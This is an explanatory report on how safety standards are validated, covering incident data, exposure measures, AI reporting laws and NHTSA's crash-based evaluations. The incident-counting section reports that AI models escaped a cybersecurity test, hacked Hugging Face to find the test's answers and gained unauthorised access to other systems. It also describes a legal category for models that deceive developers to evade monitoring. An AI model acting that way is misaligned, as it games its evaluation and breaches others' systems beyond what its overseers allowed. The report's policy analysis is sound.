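# How engineering safety standards are validated, and which methods carry over to AI

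## What a safety standard claims, and how the claim can be tested

A safety standard is a written set of requirements, legally binding or voluntary, meant to keep the risk from a product, system or organisation acceptably low. Examples include building codes, crash rules for cars, the procedures that aircraft makers follow when writing flight software, and a growing number of documents about artificial intelligence. Governments, industry committees and international bodies write these standards, and regulators, buyers and insurers rely on them when deciding whether something is safe enough to use.

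Relying on a standard involves two judgements. The first is whether a staircase, car or company meets the requirements, which is called conformance. An inspector with a tape measure can check in a minute whether a stair riser exceeds the height that a building code allows. The second is whether the requirements improve safety, since a staircase can conform to a code that does nothing for safety, or break the code and still be safe. Validating a standard means testing with evidence whether conformance reduces harm, or limits it to the level that the standard's writers claimed. For a limit on riser height, this requires counting falls on many stairs of different heights and knowing roughly how many people climbed them.

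Much of the infrastructure around standards exists to check whether systems meet them. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides the field into laws, standards, assessment procedures, the tools and metrics those procedures use, and certification. Each layer makes the one above it more specific, so that a legal requirement for fairness leads to a certificate that a particular system met particular fairness criteria. None of the five layers is meant to determine whether certified systems go on to do less harm.

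### Kinds of standard

A prescriptive standard specifies the design itself. Building codes, for example, set a maximum height for stair risers. A performance-based standard specifies a result and leaves the design open. US rules on frontal crashes limit what the instruments in a test dummy may record, and the carmaker decides how to stay within those limits. A process-based standard specifies the work that developers must do. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires developers to review the software's high-level requirements, among other things, to ensure that they satisfy the requirements of the whole system. A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation's procedures but not for its products. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a company to have an AI policy, a process for assessing AI risks and a programme of internal audits.

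Real standards don't fit neatly into these categories. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway note that people call the usual software standards both "prescriptive" and "process-based" because they consist of many specific demands arranged around a model development process. Yet a developer may meet most of those demands in any suitable way, and DO-178C explicitly permits alternative methods if the certifiers agree.

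Some kinds of standard are harder to validate than others because their requirements are less directly related to the harm they are meant to prevent. The load on a crash-test dummy's chest has a fairly direct physical relation to a broken rib. The requirements in DO-178C are less directly related to harm. They concern things like whether developers reviewed the software's requirements and how much of the program's structure the tests exercised, and none of them directly measures what the software contributes to safety, or even whether it is correct. A management-system standard affects harm through every decision the organisation makes, so a researcher who finds no effect will have a hard time telling which step failed.

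### What it could mean for a standard to "work"

The title of the NASA paper summarizes its argument that regulators are running an experiment if they accept software because it conforms to a standard and nobody knows whether the standard works. They learn the result only after the software is in service. If nobody has arranged to collect the right data, the experiment is unplanned and probably won't yield a definite answer. Academics, engineers and regulators met on 13 May 2014 for a workshop on planning it better. Graydon and Holloway also wrote up the workshop at greater length in a 2015 NASA memorandum.

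Before collecting data on whether a safety standard works, researchers have to decide what "works" means. Ideally the standard would define this, but few standards state their aims as testable hypotheses. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, offers "guidance to help avoid" certain risks, and it is hard to think of an accident record that would prove such a statement false. Graydon and Holloway drew four broad meanings of "works" from the workshop.

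- **Bounding uncertainty.** Use of the standard reduces the doubt about whether a system is safe (or correct) and keeps what remains within a limit. Each requirement serves as a filter that may catch faults the other filters missed, and certifiers then judge whether the faults still left pose an unacceptable risk.
- **Addressing particular mistakes.** Developers who use the standard make fewer of a known set of errors, or catch more of them. The set might come from past accidents.
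- **Promoting competence.** Developers learn good practice from the standard, or the effort of conforming keeps incompetent firms out of the market.
- **Giving certifiers a lever.** An assessor who can refuse a certificate can press for a safer design, even where the text is vague.

When deciding whether to let a system into use, a regulator most needs a standard to bound uncertainty, and many people mean this when they say that a standard works. Graydon and Holloway judged that nobody knew enough to say whether any software standard works in this sense. Whether a standard addresses particular mistakes is easier to study, but rules aimed at such mistakes lose their value as technology changes. For example, a rule against most backward jumps may once have prevented errors in assembly language, in which programmers write out each machine instruction, but it makes no sense for most software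 in modern languages.

The choice of meaning determines which study would be informative. If a standard does good by keeping bad firms out, a comparison among conforming firms would find no benefit, because the firms that would have caused the harm are missing from the data. If the benefit instead comes from assessors using their leverage, a close reading of the standard's text would not reveal it, and a country that copied the text without the assessors would not get it.

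Correctness is also different from safety. Conformance to DO-178C is evidence that software does what its requirements specify, but the standard doesn't cover the safety analysis behind those requirements. This gap matters because some evidence suggests that wrong requirements cause more trouble than faulty implementation of right ones. ISO 26262 does include a hazard assessment, but its requirements apply to an electronic stability control system only if the carmaker fits one, and the decision whether to fit one may matter more for safety than anything in the standard.

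Even a well-supported finding about whether a standard works holds only for some range of systems. DO-178C requires more rigour where a software failure would do more harm to the aircraft and the people aboard. For a drone with nobody aboard, losing the aircraft may matter far less than hitting an airliner, so a standard that works for passenger jets could focus on the wrong failures when applied to drones. A study also needs to estimate how much better one standard works than another. If it shows only which is better, it can be of little use to a regulator who has to weigh the improvement against its cost.

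### The text, the practice and the recipe

Researchers must also decide what to examine. The text of a standard is the easiest thing to study, because one person can check it for ambiguity, or reconstruct its implied argument and look for flaws, without any company's permission. But companies interpret the same words differently, and researchers can learn little about safety from the text when nobody knows what its requirements achieve in practice.

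Studying the standard as companies apply it avoids this problem. A researcher might compare defect or accident records across systems built to different standards, or to different levels of rigour within one standard. The records reflect the standard's effect even if the mechanism is unknown. But most of them belong to private firms, which worry about competitors and lawsuits. Firms also apply the standard in different ways, which adds noise, and methods may have changed by the time enough data has accumulated.

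The remaining object is what Graydon and Holloway call a recipe, the set of practices a developer uses to conform. One team may rely on manual code review, another on a programming language that allows mathematical proof of some properties, and both may conform. Findings about a recipe apply, to a degree, wherever people use it, but they leave out whatever certification adds by itself. If engineers work more carefully because an outside auditor is coming, a firm that follows the same recipe without the auditor should expect worse results.

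Graydon and Holloway describe several strategies for gathering the evidence. Measuring the effect directly, by accident rates or defect counts, requires no theory of how the standard works, but it needs enough accidents or defects to count. A researcher can instead test the parts of a standard one at a time, by experiment if possible, but the parts may depend on one another. Testing necessary conditions, such as whether different assessors read a requirement the same way, can show that a standard fails but not that it works. A committee that adds a requirement to fix a known problem can check whether the problem goes away, but it may miss new problems that the requirement creates. Graydon and Holloway recommend combining these strategies, much as programmers test both small units and whole systems because each kind of test misses some faults.

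### Why a good safety record proves little

Defenders of software standards often point to aviation, which uses them and has an excellent safety record. Graydon and Holloway, who work in aviation, find this argument unconvincing. Conformance and safety may occur together because both result from something else, such as developers' care. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Nobody has measured the correlation between conformance and safety, either. Many systems have not run long enough to show how often very rare failures happen, standards change over the years, and some assessors are reportedly lenient. A standard that worked well for older aircraft might also be less effective for systems with more complex processors, more network connections or more autonomy.

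A better argument compares rates of harm with and without the standard, as in this invented example. Suppose that warehouses with a safety certificate report 30 serious injuries in a year, and warehouses without one report 80. Comparing them fairly requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. If people worked 10 million hours in the certified warehouses and 20 million in the others, the rates (harm divided by exposure) are 3 and 4 injuries per million hours. The uncertified warehouses are the comparison group, used to estimate what would have happened in the certified ones without the certificate. If that estimate is sound, the certificate's effectiveness, the percentage by which it reduces the harm, is 25%. Calculating it from the raw counts would have given more than 60%.

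Uncertified warehouses may be a poor comparison for certified ones. If certified warehouses tend to be newer, with separate lanes for forklifts, the buildings could account for their lower injury rate. This is called confounding, where a third factor is associated with both the standard and the outcome. The form that most affects voluntary standards is a selection effect, where safer organisations, which would have had fewer injuries anyway, are more likely to adopt the standard. Assigning certificates by lottery would remove both problems on average, but regulators rarely have that option, so researchers have to look for situations that come close to it.

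Chance has to be considered separately, because a slightly luckier or unluckier year would have changed the counts. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For two counts *a* and *b*, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of their rates is roughly the square root of 1/*a* + 1/*b*. With 30 and 80 injuries, the standard error is 0.21 and the interval runs from a 51% reduction to a 14% increase, so the data are consistent with the certificate having no effect. With ten times the injuries and ten times the hours, the estimate would still be a 25% reduction, but the interval would narrow to reductions between 14% and 34%.

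Hours cancel out of that formula, so precision depends on the number of injuries. The safer an industry is, the more hours of exposure a researcher needs to reach a given precision. More data doesn't reduce confounding, however. If firms that seek certificates differ from firms that don't, a study of ten times as many warehouses would only measure that difference more precisely.

### AI standards in December 2026

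Several AI standards are now in use, and more are being developed. None has a stated aim that specifies both a harm and a rate or reduction that a researcher could check.

The most general of these standards is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. ISO/IEC (2026) lists a European edition, dated 18 March 2026, as current. *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the British standards body BSI's page on that edition, confirms that the requirements did not change and that organisations can obtain certification. The full text is available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical adoption. The standard's declared purpose is to help an organisation develop, provide or use AI systems "responsibly in pursuing its objectives" and meet its obligations. It defines "effectiveness"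 as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. The organisation sets its own objectives, which need be measurable only "if practicable". It also decides which risks are acceptable, and its managers approve any remaining risk.

A company could therefore be fully effective, as ISO/IEC 42001 defines the term, while its AI systems harmed as many people as before. A note in the standard states that a control may not have the effect its users intended, and organisations must monitor whether their controls work. This monitoring could produce useful data, but two certified companies may have monitored different things against different targets, which makes their results hard to pool.

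In the European Union, standards have a legal function. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The only such standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). *Horizon Scanner* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the presumption covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management.

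The rest are late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists drafts on risk management, logging, human oversight, bias and cybersecurity among those still unfinished in July 2026. In *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in the drafting, says it expects the remaining standards by early 2027. By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for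 general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It points their developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

The claimed benefits of EN 18286 are mostly legal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes legal certainty and a clearer way to demonstrate conformity. The October 2025 draft, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), explains "quality" as compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers, although it also explicitly requires them to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The closest claim to one about harm is in a CEN-CENELEC news item, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which says the standard means "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" for consumers but gives no measure of how much stronger. The European Commission reviews each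 standard before citing it, but its *General FAQ* describes this review as a check on whether the text accurately reflects the law.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary framework for managing AI risks to individuals, organisations and society. NIST is revising the first version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), partly because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST promises to review the framework's "usefulness" regularly. Those reviews could consider evidence, but NIST does not specify a reduction in harm as the test. In April 2026 the agency also proposed a companion document for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

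State laws instead make developers write the rules. A safety framework is an AI developer's published account of how it assesses severe risks from its models and decides what safeguards they need. California's SB 53 has required such frameworks from large developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027, as the trade news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both laws also require incident reports. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of these requirements sets a permitted level of harm. A developer could put a testable prediction into its framework, but another could pass the same audit by writing a looser framework and following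 it fully.

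## Counting incidents and measuring exposure

The warehouse comparison needed only two injury counts and two totals of hours worked. In real industries, researchers often can't get reliable numbers like these. Whether they can depends on decisions made years earlier about which events to record, who must report them and what other details to include.

An incident record used to validate a standard needs a definition of the event that two people would apply in the same way. It must include nearly all the events that meet the definition, or a known share of them. It also needs a severity scale, because a standard might prevent deaths while minor injuries rise, and a single total would hide this. The record must identify each system precisely enough to show whether it conformed to the standard at the time. For software, this means recording the version and settings. Someone also has to measure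 exposure for the same systems over the same period.

Incomplete reporting is especially troublesome because a standard can change how much people report. Suppose the warehouse certificate requires managers to log every injury, so that certified warehouses report 90% of their serious injuries and the others report 60%. The 30 injuries reported by certified warehouses then represent about 33 actual injuries, and the 80 reported by the others represent about 133. The true rates are 3.3 and 6.7 per million hours, so the certificate's effectiveness is 50%, not the 25% calculated from reported injuries. Reporting can also make a certificate look more effective than it is, since a warehouse that might lose its certificate after too many injuries has a reason to hide them.

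### Three established systems

The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is a census of fatal crashes that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has kept since 1975. It covers crashes that involve a motor vehicle on a road open to the public and kill someone within 30 days. The census misses few of these crashes because several separate documents record each death. Analysts in each state combine police reports with death certificates, coroners' findings and vehicle registration files. They also record how badly each person was hurt and the vehicle's identification number. Researchers can use that number to work out the model and year, and often whether the car had a particular safety device.

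The Federal Highway Administration estimates exposure as total miles driven, based partly on roadside traffic counters. In 2023, 40,901 people died over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, a rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. But the mileage estimate doesn't distinguish between models of car, so a study of one safety device needs a substitute, such as the number of registered cars that have the device.

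FARS is nearly complete because it covers only fatal crashes. NHTSA has estimated that more than half of the crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police, so a count of those crashes would depend partly on how willing drivers were to report them.

Nuclear plants have too few accidents for a count of deaths to be informative, so US regulators collect reports of events much further from harm. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.73, a plant's operator must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a written report within 60 days of discovering any listed event. These events include most unplanned activations of the system that shuts down the reactor, and any condition that could have stopped a safety system from working. The operator must report them even if they caused no harm or started with a minor part. The report must describe the plant's state before the event, the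 cause, and the manufacturer and model of each component that failed.

Plant operators would find it hard to conceal many of these events, because NRC inspectors work at every site and people notice when a reactor stops supplying electricity. Operators also report how many hours each reactor ran, so the NRC can publish the rate of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. A reactor with two shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 1.75. The severity scale is weaker than the one in FARS because operators assess the consequences in prose, although NRC staff later calculate scores for the more serious events. The counts also depend on the reporting rules. When the NRC dropped many minor events from its requirements in the early 1980s, the number of reports fell sharply even though the plants had not suddenly improved.

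The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was set up to share safety warnings between airlines. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier, but pilots at other airlines had not been warned. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which pays for the system, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days.

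ASRS has received more than two million reports, many of them about hazards that no inspector would have seen. The reports don't show how often events happen, because reporting is voluntary and pilots have more reason to file when they fear a penalty. If reports of altitude mistakes double, pilots may be making more mistakes, or a newsletter may have reminded them that filing can waive a penalty. The count gives only a minimum number of events. Airlines know their flight hours almost exactly, but calculating a rate also requires knowing what share of events people report, which nobody knows.

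### How a doubling can hide an improvement

In this invented example, use of an AI system doubles from one year to the next. Over the same period, its developer adopts a safety standard and makes incidents easier to report.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 10 million | 20 million |
| True incidents per million tasks | 20 | 12.5 |
| True incidents | 200 | 250 |
| Share reported | 25% | 40% |
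| Reported incidents | 50 | 100 |

A journalist who has only the reported incidents in the bottom row will write that incidents doubled. An analyst who also knows the number of tasks will find five reported incidents per million tasks in both years, and may conclude that the standard had no effect. Only someone who also knows what share of incidents was reported can calculate that the true rate fell by 37.5%. The total number of incidents, including unreported ones, still rose by a quarter, which may matter more to the public than the rate.

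The number of reported incidents is exposure multiplied by the true incident rate and the share of incidents reported. Here, exposure doubled, the true rate fell by 37.5% and the share reported rose by 60%, so the number of reported incidents doubled. An analyst who knows only that number can't work out any of the three factors.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate what share of incidents is reported by comparing two independent lists. Suppose one list has 50 incidents, another has 40, and 10 appear on both. The second list includes 20% of the incidents on the first, so if it also includes 20% of all incidents, there were 200 in total. The method fails when both lists draw on the same sources, because the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small.

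### Counts of AI incidents

A coalition of universities, companies and non-profits maintains the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026 and averaged more than 300 a month over recent months. Both sets of figures come from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

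At that pace, the OECD monitor finds about ten times as many incidents in a year as the AI Incident Database, even though its definition of an incident is narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD defines an incident by actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. The difference in counts probably comes more from how incidents are collected. The OECD monitor scans news outlets, whereas people submit reports to the AI Incident Database and editors approve them.

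Those editors also decide by hand which reports describe the same event. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this matching in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, partly because human judgement can make it inconsistent. Their copy of the database had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, nearly five per incident. Even a single entry can leave the severity unclear. In one, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital, but the press reports behind the entry also mention 54 workers who needed treatment and one in critical condition. The database hosts several schemes for classifying harm, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to every incident.

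Counts drawn largely from news can't yield rates, even when the exposure is known. Journalists choose stories because they are new or shocking, so the share of incidents they cover differs between kinds of harm and changes over time. An editor might run the first story about a lawyer who cites court cases that a chatbot invented but ignore the five-hundredth, so the count could fall while the harm spread. Comparing the two databases wouldn't reveal the missing share, because both rely heavily on the press.

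The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Automated monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

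The Hugging Face breach also shows how much a count depends on what is treated as one incident. According to the Assembly's paper, the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions in about four days and reached accounts on several other online services. A database could reasonably record this as one incident or as one per affected organisation. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. Crashes rarely raise this question because each happens at a particular place and time.

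The model's name would also not be enough to identify the system. One of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, but the company had turned off the safety filters that its customers' version used. Recording the breach under "GPT-5.6 Sol" would wrongly attribute it to the public version. To test whether a standard for deployed models works, a researcher would need to know which safeguards were on, what tools the model could use and what its operators had permitted. A researcher would want both the product's registration and version numbers, which the European Commission's reporting template includes, and details of how people were using the system and how autonomous it was, on which the OECD's proposed format places more emphasis.

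### The denominator problem

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. The problem is largely absent for self-driving cars because their mileage is available and their operators have to report crashes. Nearly all of the largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes. For deepfakes, it isn't even clear whether the denominator should be the number of synthetic files, people who see them or situations in which one could do harm.

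Santoro finds three candidates for the denominator of an incident rate in health care. A hospital could count every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to its recommendation, or every patient encounter in which it was active. Suppose ten patients are harmed in a year when the system produces a million outputs, informs 50,000 decisions and is active in 20,000 encounters. The rate is 10 per million outputs, 200 per million decisions or 500 per million encounters. If the vendor then doubles the system's output by adding alerts that nobody reads, the rate per output halves even though patients are no safer.

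Counting decisions measures exposure at the moment when AI could change the care. Hospitals could do this if their electronic records marked those decisions, but most records don't. Santoro adds that even an accurate rate wouldn't show that AI caused the harm, and that researchers would have to compare assisted with unassisted care to show this. He also wants the denominator split by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since the average can be acceptable even when one group's rate is high.

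For general-purpose models, candidate units of exposure include users, sessions, tasks and agent-hours (the time AI agents spend running). Users are the easiest to count, but one may ask for a recipe while another leaves a hundred agents working overnight. Sessions also vary widely, from a single question to two days of programming. Tasks are closer to what people want from the system, but someone has to define where a task begins and ends so that splitting work into ten subtasks doesn't make an agent appear ten times safer.

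Agent-hours resemble the running hours of a reactor, but agents' speed changes. If a new version finishes the same task in half the time, with the same chance of an incident, its incident rate doubles per hour but stays the same per task. A developer could then report whichever figure looked better, unless a standard fixed the measure in advance.

The measure of exposure should depend on the harm. For break-ins, it should probably be the number of tasks, or hours, in which agents had the tools to attack something, including those in the developer's own tests. Adding billions of ordinary chats would only dilute the rate. For harm to users' mental health, the number of users and their hours of conversation would be better measures. Developers that run models on their own servers could log several measures at once, but these logs would miss open-weight models that people download and run elsewhere.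 *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that the developers of such models have trouble observing even the incidents.

### What developers must report

Laws that require incident reports could provide a more complete count than press coverage does. The main laws differ more in what triggers a report than in how soon it is due.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
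|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same threshold | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What they report | "Critical safety incidents" | Same term and essentially the same definition | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
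| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, one after a loss of control of the model and the other after unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

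Jonathan Snow, an official in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law arguably didn't apply. The breach caused no physical injury and little financial loss, so only the fourth category could apply. Whether the models deceived OpenAI was open to dispute when they wrote, and a material increase in catastrophic risk would be even harder to show. A developer might have to investigate an incident thoroughly to learn whether it must file a report, although the reports are supposed to produce that information.

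The office argues in its defence that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A wider duty would also create more work for developers and for the officials who read the reports. But the nuclear rule shows that an authority can collect reports of events well short of harm if staff can observe most of the triggers, such as a reactor shutdown. An AI law could similarly require a report whenever a model reaches a network that its operators meant to block, regardless of what anyone thinks the model intended. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research group, recommends including near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes trying legal protection for developers that report early and candidly, similar to the waiver for pilots.

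New York's shorter deadline doesn't expand which events must be reported. An earlier version of the RAISE Act tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's categories. Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois uses them too. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both California and New York require a faster warning, within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police. New York has already opened its reporting portal, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

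Article 73 has a lower threshold for harm. One death or serious harm to one person's health counts as a serious incident, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. So do serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) criticised the Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that one system causes each incident. Its example is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose although no single system had failed.

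Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules in the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The duty should therefore have little practical effect until those sections apply. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" already have a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI.

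Even reports of qualifying incidents may contain little usable data. In California, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four items. Neither list includes the model's version, its safeguards or any measure of exposure. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's regulator can add requirements, including for information after an incident. The regulator could therefore ask for these details without a new law.

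### What outside researchers can see

Anyone can download FARS data, read nuclear plants' event reports, or search the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and ASRS reports, which have had names removed. The public doesn't have the same access to the reports that AI developers must file. California and New York exempt them from their public records laws, and Article 78 of the AI Act binds European authorities to confidentiality. Members of the public can submit their own reports to California or New York, but this doesn't let them read anyone else's.

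Researchers will instead get yearly summaries of anonymised, aggregated incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The summaries could show whether reports were becoming more common. Without knowing the developer, model and safeguards involved, however, nobody outside the state could compare systems that met a standard with those that didn't.

California's first summary may not even show a trend. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred, none met the threshold or developers failed to report some that did.

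## Comparing harm before and after a standard takes effect

The simplest way to test a standard is to compare the rate of harm before and after it took effect, but this comparison shows very little on its own. US traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven fell by 5.6% to 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). They fell again to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). A standard that took effect at the start of 2024 would look successful even if it had no effect on deaths.

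NHTSA has used a more careful comparison since 1975. Its retrospective evaluations use real crashes to estimate how effective a safety technology is, once enough cars have it. The agency had published 82 of these evaluations by June 2014. Kahane, who had carried out many of them at the agency, reviewed their results in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015). Several of the results contradicted the agency's predictions.

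### Crashes that the change could not affect

Carmakers usually introduce a new device at the start of a model year, so nearly identical cars with and without it share the roads for years. NHTSA's analysts compare cars from the last year or two before the change with cars from the first year or two after it. This short window leaves little time for other features of the car to change.

To stand in for the missing mileage of each model, the analysts count a second set of crashes, which the device couldn't have affected, as a control group. If the newer cars simply travel more, both kinds of crash should increase in the same proportion and the ratio between them should stay the same. If the device works, the ratio should fall. Effectiveness is the percentage by which it falls:

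effectiveness = 1 − (affected crashes after ÷ control crashes after) / (affected crashes before ÷ control crashes before)

A third brake light, mounted in the middle of the car and higher than the other two, gives a simple example. NHTSA required it on new passenger cars from September 1985, so all 1986 models had it and most 1985 models didn't. The light should stop other drivers from running into the back of a car, but it has little to do with other crashes. Florida's crash records for 1987 show the following:

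| Cars | Hit from behind | Other crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 models (about 10% with the light) | 6,773 | 22,959 | 0.2950 |
| 1986 models (all with the light) | 7,161 | 25,989 | 0.2755 |

The newer cars had more rear impacts, but they also had 13% more crashes of other kinds. The ratio of rear impacts to other crashes fell from 0.2950 to 0.2755, which puts the light's effectiveness at 6.6%, whereas a count of rear impacts alone would suggest that the light did harm. The 6.6% figure is too low because newer cars in general have more rear impacts relative to other crashes. NHTSA's analysts corrected for the cars' age and repeated the calculation in eight states.

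Choosing the control group takes judgement. To evaluate front air bags, the analysts used deaths in side, rear and other crashes where they have little effect as the control group. In the cars they studied, 5,434 drivers without an air bag died in frontal crashes and 2,860 in the control crashes. The numbers for drivers with an air bag were 3,360 and 2,223. The formula gives a 20% reduction in frontal deaths. Calculated as in the warehouse example, but with all four counts under the square root, the confidence interval runs from about 15% to 26%. Frontal crashes caused about two-thirds of the deaths, so the reduction in all drivers' deaths was 13%.

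A second calculation used the front passenger as the control. For several years, many models had an air bag for the driver but none for the passenger, so the two could be compared in the same crash. This method gave 11%. The two control groups have different weaknesses, so the agreement between the results is better evidence than either figure alone. NHTSA settled on 12%.

A control group may not stay valid for long. Carmakers later began to fit side air bags, which reduced deaths in side crashes too. To evaluate a newer generation of front air bags, NHTSA had to compare against deaths among the pedestrians and cyclists the cars hit.

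Sometimes nobody has recorded which vehicles have the device. Police didn't note in their crash reports whether heavy trailers had the reflective tape that makes them visible at night, so NHTSA arranged for police in Florida and Pennsylvania to fill in an extra form about each trailer from 1997 to 1999. The forms showed that the tape reduced collisions with the sides and backs of trailers in the dark by 29%, more than the 15% to 25% the agency had predicted.

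### From single devices to 613,501 lives

A modern car has many safety devices, and analysts can't simply add up their percentages. Kahane explains why in a shorter paper on the same research, using the example of 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology.

| Technology added | Effectiveness | Deaths remaining | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | – |
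| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Lap-and-shoulder belts, worn by every driver | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Front air bags | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

The three devices together save 619 lives. Adding their percentages would give 794, but a belt can't save a driver whom the steering column has already saved, so each percentage applies only to the deaths that remain. NHTSA estimated the percentages this way, evaluating belts in cars that already had the steering column and air bags in cars that had both.

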